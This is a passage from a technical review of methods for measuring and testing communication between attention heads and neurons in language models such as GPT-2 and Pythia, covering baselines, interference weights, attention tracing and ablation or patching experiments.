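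Avoidance is also much rarer in the peer comparison. About 42 percent of the possible connections in GPT-2 small are avoidant when compared with random rotation. When compared with their peers, only 28 connections on the value route score exceptionally low, and almost none do on the other two routes. This is partly because the peer threshold is stricter and because scores can't fall below zero, which makes low outliers rare. Even so, most avoidance in this model seems to belong to groups of heads rather than to individual pairs.

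About 6 percent of head pairs one to five layers apart have at least one selected connection, compared with 11 to 14 percent of pairs seven or more layers apart. Each distance has its own baseline, so this means that a larger share of distant pairs stand out from other pairs at the same distance, not that distant heads overlap more on average.

Scores between pairs of neurons need much less correction. Their spread was within 3 percent of what random directions would produce, so the rotation baseline describes most pairs well. The rare strong links between neurons are exceptional by either standard.

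### Heads that overlap with everything

Comparing scores by route and distance removes what is common to a whole group, but not what is unusual about one head. In GPT-2 small, most heads in layers 0 and 1 write along directions that many later heads read. Such a head can score strongly with dozens of readers, and the false discovery procedure may select all of those pairs.

Suppose most heads put 5 percent of their squared weight on $v$, but one writer and one reader each put 30 percent on it. A typical pair has a squared score of 0.0037. The unusual pair has 0.091, about 25 times as much, and would easily be selected. But the unusual writer also scores 0.016 with typical readers, and the unusual reader scores 0.016 with typical writers. Comparing the pair with

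$$\frac{\text{writer's typical } C^2 \times \text{reader's typical } C^2}{\text{overall typical } C^2} = \frac{0.016 \times 0.016}{0.0037} \approx 0.07$$

accounts for most of its score. The pair is only about 1.3 times as strong as its two members would lead us to expect.

This adjustment would be a useful addition to Wang's method. For example, it would show whether previous-token head 4.11 has a specific link to the induction heads or just overlaps with the keys of many heads. But it would also lower the scores of heads that really do broadcast to the whole model, so it is suitable for finding specific links but not these hubs.

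### Matching or removing the common directions

Neuroscientists often compare subspaces of brain activity, and a few patterns dominate almost all of that activity. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found that activity before a reach, which prepares it, and activity during the reach occupy perpendicular subspaces. They compared the overlap with the overlap between random subspaces drawn to follow the data's covariance, so that directions with more activity were more likely to appear in both random subspaces. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* made a similar comparison and found much less overlap than between random subspaces, in both recordings and a network model.

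The same idea works for attention heads:

1. Estimate how strongly writers of the relevant type use each direction, as a covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. Do the same for readers to get $\Sigma_R$, and leave the tested pair out of both.
2. Draw 64 random vectors with covariance $\Sigma_W$ and 64 with covariance $\Sigma_R$.
3. To test a projection kernel, turn each set into an orthonormal basis. To test a composition score, keep the singular directions of each set but give them the gains of the real head.
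4. Compute the overlap, and repeat many times to get a null distribution.

If writers and readers both favour $v$, the random sets will too, and the example pair will look ordinary. If they favour different directions, the expected overlap falls below $1/d$, and a pair that seems to overlap unusually little may turn out to be typical. Yamagiwa and colleagues recommend developing a baseline from the observed weights, and covariance matching would be one way to do it.

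The strictest test is to remove the common directions from both components, as in the worked example. If a pair's overlap is still unusually high, the two components must share other directions. But a pair whose overlap falls to chance level may have been communicating along a direction that was removed, so the test can confirm a specific link but can't rule one out.

There is also no single correct set of directions to remove. Wang compared the plane spanned by the top two principal components of the activations with the plane spanned by the two coordinates that have the largest activations. In five of six models, these planes nearly shared a direction, with a largest principal cosine of at least 0.93. Wang also derived two directions mainly from the weights, and their plane was largely different from the other two. At least one of its two principal cosines with each was always 0.35 or lower.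 Removing the dominant activation directions can therefore leave shared weight directions in place. It is safer to remove 1, 2, 5 and 10 directions of each kind in turn and check whether the pair keeps its rank.

### Common directions that set thresholds

Subtracting what components have in common is a reasonable way to find specific links, but the model may still use the part subtracted.

Tuomi found that the average stream vector in Phi-2 keeps most neurons off most of the time. If a neuron has read vector $r$ and bias $c$, and $b$ is the average of the normalised stream, the neuron's average input is $r^\top b + c$. In the middle layers, the median of $r^\top b$ was between −1.1 and −1.5. The biases could have served the same purpose, but their median was only about −0.02.

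To test this, Tuomi removed the stream's component along the average direction at the input of layer 10. The share of neuron outputs above 0.5 rose from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. Removing an equally long component along a random direction had very little effect, and so did the same intervention in an untrained copy. Moving the component onto a random direction raised the share almost as much as removing it, while moving it onto the average direction of layer 18 changed almost nothing. The neurons therefore depend on this particular direction, not just on the vector's length.

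If the average vector is removed at a single layer, later layers gradually rebuild it. When Tuomi removed it at all the measured layers from layer 6 onwards, the model's loss rose by 4.75 nats. Loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so the typical probability the model gave that token fell by a factor of more than 100. Six other models also use the average direction to keep neurons inactive, but in two models from the OPT family another learned constant cancels it.

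An overlap score barely reflects this effect. The cosine between a neuron's read vector and the average direction is typically only 0.07 to 0.12, so that direction accounts for about 1 percent of the neuron's squared weight. The effect is large because the stream always has a large projection onto the average direction. A score based on weights doesn't measure how much of the stream lies along the directions a component reads from.

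A constant vector carries no information about a particular text, so in that sense the average direction is not a communication channel. But a component could vary how much it writes along that direction, which would shift the thresholds of thousands of neurons at once. This would probably affect the model's predictions, since adding noise along the average direction damaged Phi-2's predictions 8 to 42 times as much as equally strong noise along a random direction.

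### Deleting two shared directions

Wang tested shared directions in a different way. To find them, Wang added up the weights of all the components that attention involves:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\text{tr}(XX^\top)}$$

Here $X$ runs over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the model's embedding, position and output matrices. Dividing by the trace gives each matrix equal weight. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these matrices use most.

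Wang picked the two of the top ten eigenvectors that overlap most with position information relative to token information, reasoning that copying an earlier sequence requires position information. They are not simply the two most widely shared directions. The Pythia models have no position matrix, so Wang estimated position information from activations, and the choice for those models therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

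Wang then removed both directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction. The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The benefit of copying is the average loss on the first block minus that on the second. The table shows how much of this benefit each deletion removed, then how much it raised the loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two activation components | Two random directions |
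|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

In all six models, removing two dimensions out of hundreds or thousands eliminates 82 to 96 percent of the benefit of copying, so widely shared directions can be essential.

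It is still unclear whether they are essential to copying in particular. A rise of 1.6 nats means that GPT-2 small's typical probability for the correct next token is five times lower. For Pythia-2.8B, the rise of 9.7 nats makes it about 16,000 times lower. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so Pythia-2.8B now predicts text about as badly as a uniform guess, or worse, and would fail almost any test.

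This broad damage occurs in the two largest models but also in Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 small, so it seems to depend on model family rather than size. The best evidence for a selective effect comes from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where the text loss rose by much less than when Wang deleted the top activation components. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the estimated position information removed slightly more of the benefit (87.9 percent) and damaged ordinary text less (6.5 nats).

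Even in GPT-2 small, the deletion is fairly unselective. Freezing a group of 30 heads (discussed later) removed 94.7 percent of the benefit and raised text loss by only 0.5 nats.

Random directions are also a weak control, because the stream has little content along most of them. A fairer control would delete shared directions that carry as much of the stream but are unrelated to position. Wang came closest to this by deleting the two leading eigenvectors of $S$ in Pythia-160M, regardless of their relation to position. This removed only 46 percent of the benefit, which supports the idea that position matters, but the evidence is a single comparison in a badly damaged model.

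In a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, anisotropy made the random control uninformative. A single dimension holds 43 percent of the variance of the model's stream, and deleting two random directions removed 60 to 98 percent of the copying benefit. This is probably because any random direction overlaps slightly with the dominant one, whose values are so large that even a slight overlap has a large effect. Wang therefore left the model out of the comparison.

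Tuomi's results suggest one reason why deleting these directions hurts performance on ordinary text so much. Deleting a direction removes both the constant part of the stream's component along it, which may hold neurons at their thresholds, and the part that varies with the text. Replacing each component with its average would keep the constant part and remove only the variation. If copying still failed but performance on ordinary text recovered, that would be much better evidence that these directions carry the information copying requires.

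## Checking whether an aligned pair is used on real inputs

A pair that is far better aligned than other pairs may still pass nothing on real text, because the writer may be inactive whenever the reader could respond. A second connection may also cancel the first, or the alignment may be a side effect of storing many features in few dimensions. Researchers therefore run the model on text and measure how each writer's output affects its reader.

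### Alignment as a side effect of packing

Language models represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a component that reads one feature also picks up parts of others. Researchers at Anthropic call the connections that arise this way *interference weights* when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

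Five features spaced evenly in a plane, like the corners of a pentagon, show how large these weights can be. If every direction has length 1 and the model reads and writes each feature along the same direction, a feature's connection to itself is 1. Its connection to each neighbour is $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$, and to each of the other two features $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. That last connection looks strong even if the two features are unrelated. If the reader applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the connection does little harm because it matters only when both features are present.

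*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a small network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Only the 100 weights that connect features to themselves serve this task, but the other 9,900 cannot all be zero. If every feature has length 1, the matrix of weights has rank 20 and a diagonal that adds up to 100. Its squared entries must then add up to at least $100^2/20 = 500$, and the diagonal accounts for only 100 of that. The 9,900 unwanted weights therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

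When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. We could test a connection by retraining the model and checking whether the connection reappears, but this usually takes too much compute.

Useful weights were also larger than interference weights in this network, so they were easy to tell apart. The researchers then gave a second network a more complicated set of connections to learn, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In that network, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

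They also point out that "interference" has more than one reasonable definition. One is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the model had a separate dimension for every feature, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. A second is based on whether removing a weight raises the model's loss. This definition classifies each weight as a whole, and later work uses it.

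### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated the model's roughly 331 million *virtual weights*, the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities). Each virtual weight is the dot product of two directions, calculated like the composition score for two neurons but without dividing by the directions' lengths.

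For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

To find such cases, Turner and colleagues measure a weight's *effectiveness*, which estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without it. For a virtual weight $\omega$ that feeds the logit of token $j$, the formula is

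$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and the average runs over real text. The result is zero if the source is never active, and tiny if the target is never plausible when it is.

Suppose two sources are each active on 1 percent of tokens, with $s = 1$. One has a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001, and the other has a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2. The smaller weight is almost 180 times as effective.

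*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-s\omega})\right) + s\,\omega\,\mathbf{1}\{j = t\}\right]$$

where $t$ is the correct next token and $\mathbf{1}\{j = t\}$ is 1 if $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is a penalty for taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is a reward for favouring the right one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" never earns the reward, so it is harmful whenever it has any effect. But its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the probability of "utions".

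The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. Some large weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for French word endings went to tokens in Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

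Removing the least effective 70 percent of the model's virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The removed weights were not necessarily all interference, because in a larger random sample, 47.6 percent of weights were helpful on average, most of them very slightly, and 12.7 percent had no effect. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights provide 90 percent of the total benefit, if the total is the sum of each weight's individual benefit.

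Even an active connection can be misleading when viewed in isolation. One feature in this model responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from position vectors. Those vectors also reach the feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs almost cancel at every position. Their sum is a roughly constant offset, which explains little about when the feature becomes active.

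These results come from a one-layer model, so they do not include links from one head to another. They show that interference occurs in a trained language model, but how common it is between the heads of a large model remains unknown.

### Checking whether components are active together

Measuring the helpfulness of every weight required too much computation even for this tiny model. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Checking whether the source and target are ever active on the same input requires less computation.

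In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Turner and colleagues reported that many virtual weights in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. They suspected interference but did not test whether the unused weights were harmful. To downweight such connections, they used a score based on co-activation called *expected residual attribution*. It multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activity over all tokens, counting that activity as zero wherever the target is inactive. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0. A weight of 0.5 scores 0.01 if the target is active on 1 percent of tokens and the source's average activity on those tokens is 2. A variant gives more emphasis to tokens where the target is strongly active.

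This check can miss inhibition. If a source switches its target off, the two may never be active together, which makes the score zero even though the connection matters. In the line-break example, some of the most useful weights were negative weights from whitespace tokens. These weights keep the feature inactive where it would otherwise respond. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the target's activity without the weight and measuring the difference.

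For neurons, an even simpler check is to correlate their activity. Wang did this for the 2,066 wires in GPT-2 small, which are neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, their median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The most strongly aligned neurons therefore tend to have correlated activity. For pairs of whole heads, however, Li and colleagues found almost no relation between capacity and activity.

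The relationship is still modest. At a correlation of 0.31, a linear prediction from one neuron accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in the other, and half of the wires have a weaker correlation. Some of the correlation may also come from shared inputs. Keeping the signs would make the test more informative, because if the direct link is responsible, pairs with a positive cosine should mostly have a positive correlation, and pairs with a negative cosine should mostly have a negative one.

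In a transformer, we can calculate the direct contribution exactly. With the prepared weights, a neuron with activation $a$ and write vector $w$ adds $g(a)\,r^\top w/\sigma(x)$ to the input of a later neuron with read vector $r$. We can compare this amount with the later neuron's total input to see whether the connection is large enough to matter on a given token.

### Tracing the cause of one attention decision

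For attention heads, this calculation has to allow for competition between tokens. ACC++, the method introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, does so for one prompt at a time, using a single run of the model:

1. Choose a head that pays high attention from token $i$ to token $j$.
2. Split the residual stream at token $i$ into the vectors $\Delta_c(i)$ written by each earlier component $c$, including the embedding.
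3. Project each of these vectors onto each query-side singular direction $u_k$ of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. It adds $(\Delta_c(i)^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$ to the attention score before scaling, where $\sigma_k$ is the gain and $v_k$ is the matching key-side direction.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the final attention weight.
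5. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate and recompute the attention weight. Continue until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that count as causes of the attention.
6. Repeat the search on the key side. Here, removing a candidate means removing what one component writes along $v_k$ at every token the head could attend to.

The candidates on each side add up exactly to the attention score. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates per side, one for each combination of 118 earlier sources and 64 directions.

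Step 4 is necessary because a signal can add a lot to a score without affecting attention. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, whose scores after scaling are 3, 1 and 0. The first token gets 84 percent of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to all three scores doesn't change the attention. Removing one that adds 2 to only the first score leaves scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the first token's share falls to 42 percent.

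ACC++ estimates this effect with *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up small effects as the scores grow from zero to their actual values. For a head with 64 dimensions, a candidate's estimate is

$$\frac{1}{8}\int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(C_j - \sum_m p_m(t)\,C_m\right)dt$$

where $C_m$ is the candidate's contribution to the score of token $m$, and $p_m(t)$ is the attention to token $m$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The sum subtracts the candidate's average contribution, so a signal that raises every score equally gets an estimate of zero.

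The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the attention each token would get if the head spread it evenly. In the three-token example, a factor of 1.5 gives a threshold of 50 percent, so removing the second signal would be enough. A lower factor produces larger traces. The researchers chose this range from the distribution of attention weights in their models and acknowledge it is a rule of thumb.

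To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the output and works backwards. Whenever a signal comes from an earlier head, it traces what made that head attend where it did. For example, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace shows that the MLP block in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves information about Austin to the end of the sentence. The trace does not explain why the MLP block wrote that signal, because ACC++ cannot trace backwards through MLP blocks.

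### What the traces contain

ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than an earlier version of the method, which selected components and directions separately and used a linear approximation of attention. The table gives the average number of connections each version found, with the earlier version first.

| Model | IOI | Choosing a pronoun | Choosing a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 → 215 | 806 → 7 | Not reported |
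| GPT-2 small | 639 → 154 | 263 → 28 | 594 → 81 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 → 147 | 132 → 52 | 177 → 88 |

The smaller circuits matched reference circuits from earlier research about as well as the larger ones did, which suggests that many of the extra connections were unnecessary. But a connection missing from a trace may still be used. The search stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold, so it can leave out signals that also supported the attention but had lower estimates.

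The shares of interpretable signals given earlier (63 percent for GPT-2 small, 50 percent for Pythia-160M and 31 percent for Gemma-2 2B) depend on a fairly lenient standard. On equal numbers of a signal's strongest examples and random ones, the judge model's median accuracy was 70 percent for GPT-2 small and 60 percent for Gemma-2 2B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The signals also came only from IOI prompts, so the shares may differ on other text.

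The traces show that the same weights can carry different signals on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for IOI sentences fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the sentence's wording. When the researchers translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, many components were the same in every language, but some signals between them were specific to one language. A single weight-based score for a pair of heads cannot reflect these differences.

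ACC++ also covers only queries and keys, so it explains why a head attends to a token but not which earlier components supplied the information the head copies from that token. Tracing the value link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9, for example, requires a different method.

### Scoring communication on all three routes

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, propose communication scores based on what components actually write. For a head at token $i$, they take the contributions that an earlier component makes to the head's attention scores through its keys, and calculate their standard deviation across the tokens $j$:

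$$\text{std}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\Delta_c(j)\right)$$

A contribution that is the same for every token gets a score of zero, as it should. For an MLP block, the score is the length of $W_{\text{up}}^\top\Delta_c(i)$, where the columns of $W_{\text{up}}$ are the neurons' read vectors. Both formulas use the writes after the reader's normalisation step.

Unlike a composition score, these scores are high only if the writer produces a relevant vector on the given input. They are also simpler than ACC++, since they combine all of a head's directions and require no search for signals to remove. They therefore measure how strong a connection is but don't identify which directions carry it.

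To check the scores, Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They did this in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between score and drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks, depending on the model.

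These high correlations show that the method can identify influential writers, but they do not validate the scores for individual pairs, because the researchers added up each component's scores over all its readers. Some of the correlation may also reflect size, since components that write long vectors would tend to have high scores and cause more damage when removed. Comparing how well the scores and the length of each write predict this damage would show how much the scores add.

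The same paper tests specific links with a second procedure, UNPACK. It starts from a chosen output and divides the credit for that output among earlier components, through queries, keys and values, until it reaches the input tokens. Chen and colleagues applied it to heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. The table shows the rank, among earlier heads, of the top head from the expected class, and how often a head of that class appeared among the top 100 components.

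| Link | Route | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition heads to name movers | Queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads | Values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to inhibition heads | Values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Keys | 3 | 98% |

This is much better than whole-head composition scores, which Merullo and colleagues found too noisy to identify the IOI links. However, the comparison favours UNPACK, because the researchers knew which route to examine for each link and left out all heads in layer 0, which can get large scores simply from having many paths pass through them. Two of the three known duplicate-token heads are in that layer, so the result for this class depends on head 3.0.

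UNPACK also ranked duplicate-token heads first among the inputs to the induction heads' queries. The standard account of the circuit does not include this connection, which could be real or an artefact of how the method divides credit. Chen and colleagues leave this question for future work. They note that their method describes what the model computed on an input, not what would happen if something changed.

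### Why causing attention may not change the answer

ACC++ tests signals by removing them from one head's input and recalculating that head's attention, without rerunning the rest of the model. A signal can therefore pass this test and still have no effect on the model's answer.

One reason is that the head may copy similar information wherever it attends. Let $v_j$ be the head's effect on the output if it attended only to token $j$, and let $\bar{v}$ be its actual effect, the attention-weighted average of the $v_j$. Turner and colleagues show that removing a contribution to the score of token $j$ changes the head's direct effect on the output by an amount proportional to $v_j - \bar{v}$. This difference is zero if token $j$ provides the same information as the tokens that gain attention in its place.

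The ACC++ researchers checked whether the model uses the signals they had found for IOI by removing or amplifying them. This changed the model's performance more than removing or amplifying random signals did, even though it barely altered the residual stream vectors. Many of the signals therefore affect the answer, but the experiment does not show that every signal in a trace does.

Another reason is that later heads can compensate. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They found that certain heads attend to the first "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from the heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

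To get this result, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. A trace of the original run cannot include this backup, because it becomes active only after the intervention.

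## Intervening on the shared subspace

The most direct way to test whether a shared subspace matters is to change what passes through it and measure the effect on the component that reads from it and on the model's output. Narrow interventions support more specific conclusions than broad ones, but are easier to misinterpret.

### Four tests, from broad to narrow

Let $p$ be the vector the writer adds to the stream at some token, $\bar p$ the average of $p$ over many texts, and $p'$ the vector the writer adds on a different input. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis of the shared subspace. The best-matched directions from the principal-angle calculation can serve as this basis if the researcher picks them before seeing any effects.

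| Test | The writer's output becomes | What a change in behaviour supports | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the writer | $\bar p$ | The writer matters, by whatever route | Random heads from the same layers; loss on ordinary text |
| Remove the shared subspace | $p - UU^\top(p - \bar p)$ | The writer matters because of these directions | Random subspaces that hold as much of the writer's variation; loss on ordinary text |
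| Patch the shared subspace | $p + UU^\top(p' - p)$ | These directions carry something that differs between the two inputs | Random subspaces; patching the writer's whole output |
| Patch one path | The same, but only in the chosen reader's input | This reader uses what the directions carry | The same patch into other readers; the whole output on the same path |

For example, suppose a head writes along two perpendicular directions and shares only the first with the reader. It writes (4, 2) on the current input, (−2, 5) on another input and (1, 1) on average. Mean-ablating the whole head changes its output to (1, 1), while mean-ablating only the shared direction gives (1, 2). Patching the shared direction with its value from the other input gives (−2, 2). If we apply this patch only on the path to the reader, the reader receives (−2, 2) and every other component still receives (4, 2).

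Patching the path on the key route adds $W_K^\top UU^\top(p' - p)/\sigma(x)$ to the reader's key, using prepared weights and the original scale factor. If $U$ spanned the reader's key subspace, this would be the same as patching the writer's whole output into those keys. The test is therefore evidence about a narrow channel only if $U$ has far fewer dimensions than the reader can use.

The first two tests use the average output rather than zero because later components may depend on the constant part of a write, as the neurons in Phi-2 depend on the average stream vector. The loss on ordinary text measures how much general damage an intervention does. Without this measurement, deleting two widely shared directions from the stream would have seemed to impair only copying.

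### Freezing a community of heads

The largest ablation experiment guided by weights comes from Wang, who used composition scores to group heads in GPT-2 small. Wang linked two heads if at least one of the three connections between them stood out from similar connections, then used the Louvain algorithm to find groups with more internal links than expected from each head's number of links. The algorithm split 133 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community of 30 contained all five induction heads, which stayed together when Wang reran the algorithm from ten random starts.

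Wang froze every head in this community by replacing its attention-weighted average of values with that head's mean over texts and positions, so each head wrote the same vector everywhere. Wang again tested the model on copying a repeated block of random tokens. As controls, Wang froze random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Number | Copying benefit removed | Median of matched controls | Rise in text loss (nats) |
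|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Community without its induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Freezing the community stopped the copying. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, while the loss on the first block hardly changed. Freezing any of the five control sets for the whole community removed no more than 4.9 percent of the benefit.

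The weights determined which heads belong together, but Wang chose this community because it contained the known induction heads. Freezing the other four communities would be a stricter control than freezing random heads, because it would show whether this group is special or any tightly linked group matters for copying. The experiment also doesn't test any particular connection, since a frozen head stops sending information along all its directions and to every component that reads from it.

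The result is about as clear in GPT-2 medium, where freezing 47 heads removed 93.4 percent of the benefit and the controls removed 2.0 percent. It is harder to interpret in larger models, where the communities are much larger. In GPT-2 large, the community has 184 heads. Freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, and freezing random sets of the same size removed more than 20 percent of the benefit. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1 percent of the benefit. Controls with the same number of heads in each layer removed 90.5 percent, but half of their heads necessarily came from the community itself. Controls drawn only from outside the community removed 2.9 percent, but their heads were distributed differently across the layers.

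### Connections hidden by backup components

Head 4.11 has the highest key score with each of the five induction heads, but freezing it removed only 1.9 percent of the copying benefit. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model barely uses the connection identified from the weights.

The other rows of the table suggest a different explanation. Freezing the 24 heads that are neither head 4.11 nor induction heads removed 13.5 percent, but freezing them together with 4.11 removed 72.9 percent. Apparently, when either 4.11 or the group of 24 is frozen, the other can make up for much of the loss. By contrast, the separate effects of freezing the induction heads and freezing the remaining 25 heads add up to 133.7 percent, more than the 94.7 percent from freezing them all. We would expect this if the two groups perform successive steps, because breaking either step is enough to disrupt copying.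 The results therefore fit a circuit in which several interchangeable heads supply input to the induction heads.

Compensation can be even stronger in a larger model. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7 percent of the benefit.

Other components can compensate for a removed writer in two ways. They may already be sending the same signal, in which case their outputs hardly change when the writer is removed. Or they may normally do little and become active only after the removal, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. Comparing the other components' outputs before and after the intervention can distinguish these cases.

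Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the reader's queries, keys or attention directly, before later components can compensate. This shows whether the connection works but not whether it matters for the answer. Researchers can also hold later components at their original values, which prevents them from compensating but puts the model in a state it might never reach by itself. Removing several candidate writers together can expose redundancy, but it doesn't show which writer was responsible.

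### Waking a dormant pathway

Backup components can make a real connection look unused. Patching a subspace can also cause the opposite error, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network of three neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons and the output are

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

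Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from $x' = 5$. Patching the third neuron changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead adds

$$v\,v^\top(h' - h) = (2,\; 2,\; 0)$$

The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Judged by the output, this patch works as well as the other, but it leaves the third neuron unchanged. It takes the difference between the two inputs from the neuron that the output ignores and uses it to activate a neuron that stays at zero on every real input.

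An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Activity in those dimensions still varies with the text. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains a direction that appears to carry their signal when patched, even if the block plays no part in the communication.

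They found such a case in the IOI task, where they looked for the inhibition heads' signal about name order at the last token in layer 8. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The two sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names, and a successful patch would make the model choose the repeated name, the wrong answer.

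The *logit-difference decrease* is the percentage by which the intervention reduces the right name's logit advantage over the wrong name. At 100 percent the two logits are equal, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of sentences in which the model's prediction changes to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
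|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP block's neuron activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The model usually gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Patching the learned MLP direction reduces the logit difference by 46.7 percent, which lowers this ratio to roughly 6. The direction therefore appears to carry part of the signal, but removing the component that the block's output weights ignore eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer.

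Two further checks support the same conclusion. Before the patch, the block's output differed little between the two name orders along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, but the patch made this difference large. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such an effect doesn't require anything the block has learned.

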